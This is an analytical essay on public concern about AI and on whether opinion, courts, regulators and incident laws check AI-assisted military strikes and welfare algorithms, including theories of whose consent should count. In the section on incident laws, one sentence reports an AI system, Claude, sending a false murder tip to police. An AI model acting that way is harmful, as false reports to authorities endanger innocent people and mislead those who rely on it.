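High concern about AI could come from fear for oneself, anger at a risk nobody agreed to, or distrust of the companies that control the technology. The evidence for self-interest is mixed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older. Younger people have more years to lose in a catastrophe, though they would also gain more from any medical advances.

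Other results fit self-interest less well. About 8 in 10 adults in the same survey thought the government should make protecting workers a high priority, far more than the 30 percent of workers who said in March that they feared for their own jobs. Rutgers University found that 48 percent of people who use AI every day were worried about it, almost the same as the 50 percent of all Americans. If worry came mainly from getting nothing out of AI, we would expect daily users to worry less.

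Self-interest doesn't easily explain the party gap either. Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats but only 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, although a catastrophe would kill Democrats and Republicans alike. Republicans may have been following President Trump, who has opposed a slowdown. Support for keeping AI under human control was similar in both parties.

Distrust of AI companies is widespread. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 73 percent of Reuters' respondents thought the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In Australia, only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent of American adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, but 71 percent also thought they were trying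 to advance science and medicine.

Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents distrusted the leaders and 73 percent were concerned about human survival, but these figures don't show that distrust causes the concern. Anywhere from 47 to 73 percent of respondents could hold both attitudes, and about 54 percent would if the two were unrelated. Comparing concern among people who trust the companies with concern among those who don't would show whether the attitudes go together. Even if they do, fear of AI might make people distrust the companies, instead of the other way round.

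Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. The human option covered criminals and hostile governments as well as companies.

None of these surveys tests whether people object to the lack of consent, because none describes the same risk with and without people's consent. The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. People seem to want independent experts more than a public vote. But they could want experts to manage the risk and still resent not being asked whether to take it.

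A vignette experiment could test all three explanations. Respondents would read about a planned AI system that is expected to cure several common diseases within a few years. Independent inspectors estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause a disaster killing one person in ten. The versions would vary whether the disaster could happen within the next ten years or only after 2150, whether most people in every country have voted for the project or nobody has consulted them, and whether a private company or a public agency runs it. Respondents would then say whether the project should go ahead.

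Respondents who mainly fear for themselves should be much more willing to accept a disaster after 2150, when they will be dead. Those who object to imposed risks should be more accepting when there is a vote, but they might reject the later disaster even more firmly, because people who are not yet born cannot vote. If respondents mainly distrust companies, support should rise when the public agency takes over. The agency may not reassure everyone, since 39 percent of respondents in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither party to handle AI well. Respondents may also doubt the inspectors' figure when a company is in charge, or take the vote as a sign that the system is safe, so the researchers should ask everyone afterwards how likely they really think the disaster is.

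## Whether public opinion limits AI deployment, and whose acceptance should count

Public concern for the victims of an AI system protects them only if it influences the people who decide whether to use it. Whether it does is an empirical question, separate from the ethical question of whether the public's acceptance is enough to justify a decision when other people bear the risk.

### Opinion as a check on the use of force

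Voters can influence decisions about war in two ways. Leaders may follow public opinion because they fear losing support, which political scientists call responsiveness. Voters may also elect people who already share their views (selection). Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) tested both with experiments in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*.

Researchers tested whether politicians respond to public opinion by asking current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, about an invented crisis. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists had emerged from a tunnel near the Lebanese border, some had escaped back into Lebanon, and the government was considering sending special forces and planes to attack their bases. Some members read that more than 75 percent of voters wanted the attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, while others read that the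 same majority opposed it. Members were more willing to use force when the public was in favour, and they believed that defying the public would do serious political damage.

To test whether voters select leaders based on security policy, the researchers asked Israeli and American citizens to judge invented parties and candidates. Security policy affected their judgments about as much as economic or religious policy, and far more than gender, race or experience.

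Experiments are useful here because public opinion and policy can agree without either causing the other. Peace Science Digest describes a study of the campaign against the Islamic State, in which a clear threat led separately to public support and to military action. An observer who saw only the polls and the air strikes might have concluded that public support led the government to act.

The Knesset result has limits, however. According to the *Supplementary Information For "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"*, 87 of the 288 members contacted took part, and only about 21 of those participants were in office at the time. The scenario also made public opinion more likely to matter. The media had covered the crisis extensively, three quarters of voters agreed with each other, and opponents of the attack warned of Israeli casualties and retaliation against Israeli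 cities. The scenario did not mention Lebanese civilians. The result is therefore good evidence that politicians listen to voters who are informed, united and worried about their own side, but politicians may pay less attention to a smaller number of voters who are worried about foreigners.

### How the check can fail

Suppose an AI-assisted strike kills civilians by mistake. Let *q* be the chance that voters learn of it before the next election, *k* the share of voters who object once they know, and *v* the share of those objectors who change their vote because of it. The government should then expect to lose a share of the vote equal to

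$$q\,k\,v$$

Suppose 60 percent of voters would object to a practice (*k*), there is a 50 percent chance that they find out about it (*q*), and one objector in 50 would change their vote over it (*v*). The expected loss is then 0.6 percent of voters. Secrecy lowers *q*. Keeping soldiers out of danger may lower *k*, which is the worry behind the moral hazard argument about drones. If voters care more about prices or health care, *v* is low. Opinion polls usually measure only *k*, so a large majority can oppose a practice while putting almost no pressure on anyone to stop it.

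Mixed feelings may also lower *v*. A 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that Israeli opposition voters supported a war they did not expect to succeed, under a leader they did not trust, and that this ambivalence seldom turns into political action. The survey it discusses did not ask how much collateral damage was acceptable, so politicians could not have learned that from it.

The war with Iran is an example of information arriving late. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the attack. Bloomberg's sources said an unreleased Pentagon review had found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed.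 The post's headline mentions only AI and therefore overstates its role.

In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to defence secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report at least until after the 3 November elections. The report had been nearly finished for months. It does not seem to have been released in the month after the vote.

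An analyst quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) thought that the administration did not want to remind voters of the children's deaths. If that was the motive for delaying the report, officials believed the news could lose them votes, which is some evidence that public opinion matters, but also that they could avoid much of that loss by waiting. The Pentagon might have needed time to remove classified material, but that would not explain a delay tied to an election. Voters already knew about the strike from the press, but they lacked an official account of why it happened, including what part AI had played.

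### AI sold by companies

Companies are not elected, so public opinion can affect them only through customers, regulators or new laws. People who dislike a chatbot can stop using it, but welfare claimants cannot switch to another agency, and people who live near a military target are not customers of the companies that supply military AI.

Regulators can act quickly when they control a permit. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. About three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors gave up its robotaxi business the next year. The case is better evidence for the power of permits than of public opinion,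 since the department could act whether or not most Californians were angry, though the injury was public and the victim was local.

Welfare algorithms have had less visible victims. For years, the Dutch tax authority, aided by a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, which suggests that public opinion can eventually have political consequences. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats. Voters were also judging the government's handling of the pandemic, so they may have condemned the scandal and still preferred Rutte. In the formula, *k* was probably high and *v* low.

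Companies may also escape pressure because people do not know how AI systems fail. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot that were based on reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a system's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as the way developers collect and use data. If a biased algorithm rejects someone's application, she sees only the rejection, and voters who might object on her behalf do not learn about it.

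### Citizens alone

Even if public opinion fully controlled AI deployment, it would still be unclear whose opinion should count. One answer is that a government needs authorisation only from its own citizens. Sarah Song defends this view in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012). She argues that states secure the rights that allow people to take part in politics as equals, provide a setting for solidarity, and tie representatives to a definite group of voters who can hold them to account. If that group changed with every decision, nobody could know whom a representative answered to.

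On this view, Americans alone should decide whether their army uses AI to choose targets in Iran. This does not imply that Iranian lives count for less, because a citizen can believe that only Americans should vote on the war and also that the laws of war limit what they may vote for. But Iranians then depend on voters who will not share the danger and may never hear what went wrong.

A government that wants to respect its own citizens' wishes may need to ask foreigners what they want. Americans are more willing to support a military rescue when the local population consents to it, so Dill and colleagues conclude that leaders who care about the democratic legitimacy of American wars should find out what that population thinks. In practice, leaders have tended to infer consent from their own intention to help. The researchers admit that consent may be hardest to establish where the threat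 is most urgent.

On this view, the welfare case needs no special arrangement, because claimants who are citizens vote like everyone else and a democratically elected government chooses the algorithm. But equal votes give a minority little control over a system most voters will never encounter, and immigrants who claim benefits may have no vote in national elections.

### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin examines this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts by noting that a people cannot decide democratically who belongs to it, because somebody must first settle who may vote on that. Shared territory or history usually decides who belongs. Goodin thinks these matter mainly because people who live together tend to affect one another's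 interests, so the effects themselves should determine who has a say.

Applying the principle is difficult because who is affected by a decision depends on what the voters choose. If a city rejects a welfare algorithm, its claimants are not exposed to the algorithm's errors, so if only people actually affected could vote, no one could know before the vote whether the claimants qualified. Goodin therefore argues for including everyone who might be affected by any option that could come up, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Critics treat that as proof that the principle is absurd, but Goodin accepts it. Because such votes are impractical, Goodin also considers second-best arrangements, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or having it compensate them.

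Under the principle, the family near the target of a strike abroad gets a say, which the previous view denies them. That say might not protect them. The United States has about 340 million people and Iran about 90 million, so if everyone's vote counted equally, Americans could outvote Iranians by more than three to one. The principle could also give an aggressor's citizens a vote on whether the country it attacked may fight back.

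Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. The family would then count for much more than a taxpayer in Ohio. Take the invented welfare poll described earlier, in which the average slightly favoured an AI program because non-claimants gave it 53 points out of 100 and claimants, a fifth of the population, gave it 47.1. If each claimant counts *w* times as much as a non-claimant, the average falls below 50 when

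$$0.2\,w\,(50-47.1) > 0.8\,(53-50), \qquad \text{that is, when } w > 4.1$$

Counting each claimant five times would reverse the decision. That extra weight seems reasonable for a person whose rent depends on the outcome, but someone has to choose it, and here that choice determines the result. An agency that wanted the program could argue that taxpayers also have a large stake.

### Fair terms for those exposed

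The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shifts attention from who votes to how a society distributes risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he objects to the common practice of approving a risk whenever its total benefits exceed its total costs. Let *b*ᵢ be the benefit to person *i* and *r*ᵢ the harm she can expect. The common practice requires only that

$$\sum_i b_i > \sum_i r_i$$

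A large gain to one person can then justify a danger to another who gains nothing. A stricter rule would require *b*ᵢ to exceed *r*ᵢ for every person, but this would forbid much of ordinary life, since a driver endangers pedestrians who get nothing from her trip. Hansson's solution is a right not to have others expose us to risk, with exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers and pedestrians both benefit from road transport, so each can accept some risk from the other.

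Hélène Hermansson and Hansson turned this approach into a list of questions in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, how much say they have in it, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker benefits from exposing them. An AI-assisted strike does badly on nearly all of these questions. The family bears the danger, the attacking state gains, and nobody can consult the family without revealing the target.

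A defender of the strike could reply that civilians everywhere benefit from a system in which states may defend themselves under rules that limit harm. This is plausible for countries that face similar threats, but much less so when one state does most of the bombing, since its own citizens are seldom bombed. Hansson's criterion also seems to rule out some wars that most people consider just, because a bystander killed in a war of self-defence has often gained nothing from it. A supporter of the criterion could say that a grave enough emergency overrides the bystander's right, but would then owe her family an explanation and probably compensation.

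A welfare algorithm is easier to justify in these terms, because claimants share in the benefit of faster decisions. But claimants can gain on average while one group loses. In an invented example, each claimant gains 1 unit from being paid a week sooner and loses 30 units if wrongly rejected. The algorithm raises the chance of wrongful rejection by 2 percentage points for most claimants and by 5 points for immigrants, who are a fifth of claimants.

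| | Benefit per person | Expected harm per person |
|---|---|---|
| Other claimants | 1 | 0.6 |
| Immigrants | 1 | 1.5 |
| All claimants | 1 | 0.78 |

The algorithm benefits claimants as a whole, but immigrants would be better off without it. Hansson would want to know whether they gain enough from other parts of the welfare system to make up for this, or whether they lose there too. The agency could also remove the unfairness directly by having officials check every rejection of an immigrant's claim, though this would take up some of the time the algorithm saves.

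### Courts and experts

A majority that undervalues a group may be unwilling to give it extra votes or fair terms. John Hart Ely argues in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that courts should intervene mainly where the political process cannot be trusted to take a minority's interests seriously. He regards foreigners living in the United States as a fairly easy case for intervention, because they cannot vote. A similar argument supports letting expert regulators make decisions about AI risk, because they can measure an algorithm's errors among groups too small to influence an election.

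In *The Core of the Case against Judicial Review* (2006), Jeremy Waldron objects that judges disagree about rights just as voters do, and settle their disagreements by majority vote. Judicial review therefore takes away citizens' equal say without providing a better way to find the right answer. Waldron limits his argument to societies that take rights seriously and have democratic institutions that work reasonably well, and he accepts that prejudice against some minorities may call for special protection. Experts can also be wrong about what the people they protect want, just as non-claimants were wrong about what claimants wanted.

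Courts have protected some welfare claimants. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to detect benefit fraud. The court held that the law behind the system was too opaque and violated the right to private life. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation had brought the case, which shows that a group with few votes can win in court if it has lawyers.

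Victims of strikes abroad have had no such success in American courts. In 2017, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to consider a claim by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in a US drone strike, holding that judges may not second-guess such decisions. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the outcome but wrote that congressional oversight was "a joke". The ruling in effect left foreign victims to rely on the elected branches, over which they have the least influence.

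### Vulnerability and responsibility

Experts on AI see a similar separation between the people at risk and those who could reduce the risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also asked the 272 experts whose estimates of catastrophic risk appeared earlier to judge how vulnerable and how responsible different groups were. The survey ran in three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Responsibility combined the ability to reduce a risk, the obligation to do so, and the likelihood that failing to act would lead to harm.

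Saeri and colleagues describe the separation as a form of moral hazard. Their categories are too broad to show which members of the public are most exposed, since the general public includes both a villager near a military target and a shareholder in an AI company. The study also does not settle whose acceptance should count, because the people most responsible for a risk are not necessarily the ones who should decide whether to accept it. A patient, for example, decides whether to have an operation even though the surgeon is more responsible for it.

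The public seems to divide responsibility differently than the experts do. Many participants in Li and colleagues' survey called on users and the public, as well as government and industry, to deal with the risks of AI. An earlier American survey cited in the paper found that people generally gave more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations. If people partly blame users for the harm AI causes, companies may feel less pressure than the experts think they should.

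### Investigations of civilian deaths

Whoever's acceptance counts, somebody has to find out what happened. Voters cannot judge a strike they don't know about, survivors cannot claim compensation without a record, and courts need evidence. In 2022, the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, before the war with Iran. Current and former officials told her that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some of them may have had a stake in defending the programme, and nobody can check their estimate against a war fought with it in place.

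The cuts also affected the staff who investigate harm. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team responsible for reducing civilian harm at the command overseeing the war in Iran shrank from ten people to one.

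These teams had more to check. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, notes that Maven, a system that analyses images and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. Pausing in the middle of a war could be harmful, and an enemy might exploit it. These concerns apply less to an audit, which can proceed while the war continues, or to publishing its results afterwards.

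The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after the Minab strike, the command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, although the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. Using more AI could still be reasonable after an accident partly blamed on overreliance on AI, because software that compares a target list with recent satellite images might have detected a school. But because the review remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the new checks address the causes of the strike.

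The Pentagon still publishes some figures on civilian deaths, but its count for 2025 left out everyone killed in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Voters can therefore learn from a published total only about the deaths that officials have decided to include.

### Impact assessments and consultation

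An impact assessment is supposed to anticipate harm, rather than investigate it afterwards. Under the European Union's AI Act, a public body that plans to use a high-risk system, such as one that decides who is entitled to benefits, must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, and what the body will do if that happens. The introduction to the Act suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but the article on assessments does not require it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, explains that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

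Armies also assess new weapons, and an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether each one would break international law. The United States has not joined but conducts its own legal reviews. These reviews cover a weapon's legality and do not involve consulting the people who live where an army might use it. Governments seldom publish the results.

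Consultation can fail even when an agency invites the right people. Before Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, it presented the program to a council that represents benefit claimants. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that council members objected and the city went ahead with the pilot. Claimants were consulted through the council but had no power to stop the project. The city later abandoned the program because of its results, which suggested that the claimants had understood it better than its designers.

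Citizens' assemblies give the task to people chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, with 60 members. A lottery avoids the problem that enthusiasts and opponents volunteer most readily, but it gives small groups little presence. If claimants of a benefit make up 5 percent of the population, an assembly of 60 will have three on average, and the chance that it will have none at all is

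$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$$

or about one in 20. Organisers could reserve more seats for claimants, or hold a separate assembly for them and publish its conclusions alongside the other. Foreigners abroad have no chance of being drawn in a national lottery. A global one is possible, as organisers showed in 2021 when they brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change, but no government had promised to follow their advice.

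### Whose harm the incident laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers.

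Much of SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law also covers deaths and injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model or somebody steals it. The definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be Californians or Americans, so as written it applies equally to disasters in other countries.

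The law is less impartial about who causes the harm, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A state legislature could hardly regulate the army anyway, but the exclusion means that a lawful American strike abroad does not count as a catastrophic risk, even if a company's model helps choose the target.

| Law | AI-assisted strike abroad | Wrongful rejections by a welfare algorithm |
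|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Lawful federal activity excluded from catastrophic risk | Not covered unless they form part of a critical safety incident |
| AI Act (European Union) | Excluded if the system is used only for military purposes | Covered as high-risk, with duties from December 2027 |

Requiring a single large incident also leaves out harm that accumulates. An algorithm that wrongly denied 10,000 people their benefits, one at a time, would not reach the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries in one incident, even if some claimants became ill as a result. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police injured nobody, so SB 53 does not seem to have required Anthropic to report it.

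The AI Act defines harm more broadly, counting breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, along with deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A discriminatory welfare algorithm could therefore qualify without injuring anyone. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Governments defend this exclusion by arguing that defence is a national responsibility and that the laws of war already apply. Those laws determine whether an attack is permitted, but they provide no equivalent of the AI Act's impact assessment for the people under the flight path.

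### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

International rules could fill part of the gap. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the chair as saying that 128 states took part. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

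The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Yet people in all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, including the United States, rated the fully autonomous weapon the least appropriate military use of AI. They may still not support a treaty, since someone can dislike a weapon and want her country to have it if its enemies do. American diplomats probably had little reason to expect voters to punish them whichever position they took, because few voters follow disarmament conferences.

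The conference makes decisions by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. This favours governments that want no rules over small countries where larger powers might use autonomous weapons, because states can keep building the weapons for as long as there is no agreement. Brazil and six other countries proposed immediate negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed. The people most likely to live near the targets took part in Geneva only through their governments, some of which do not hold free elections.
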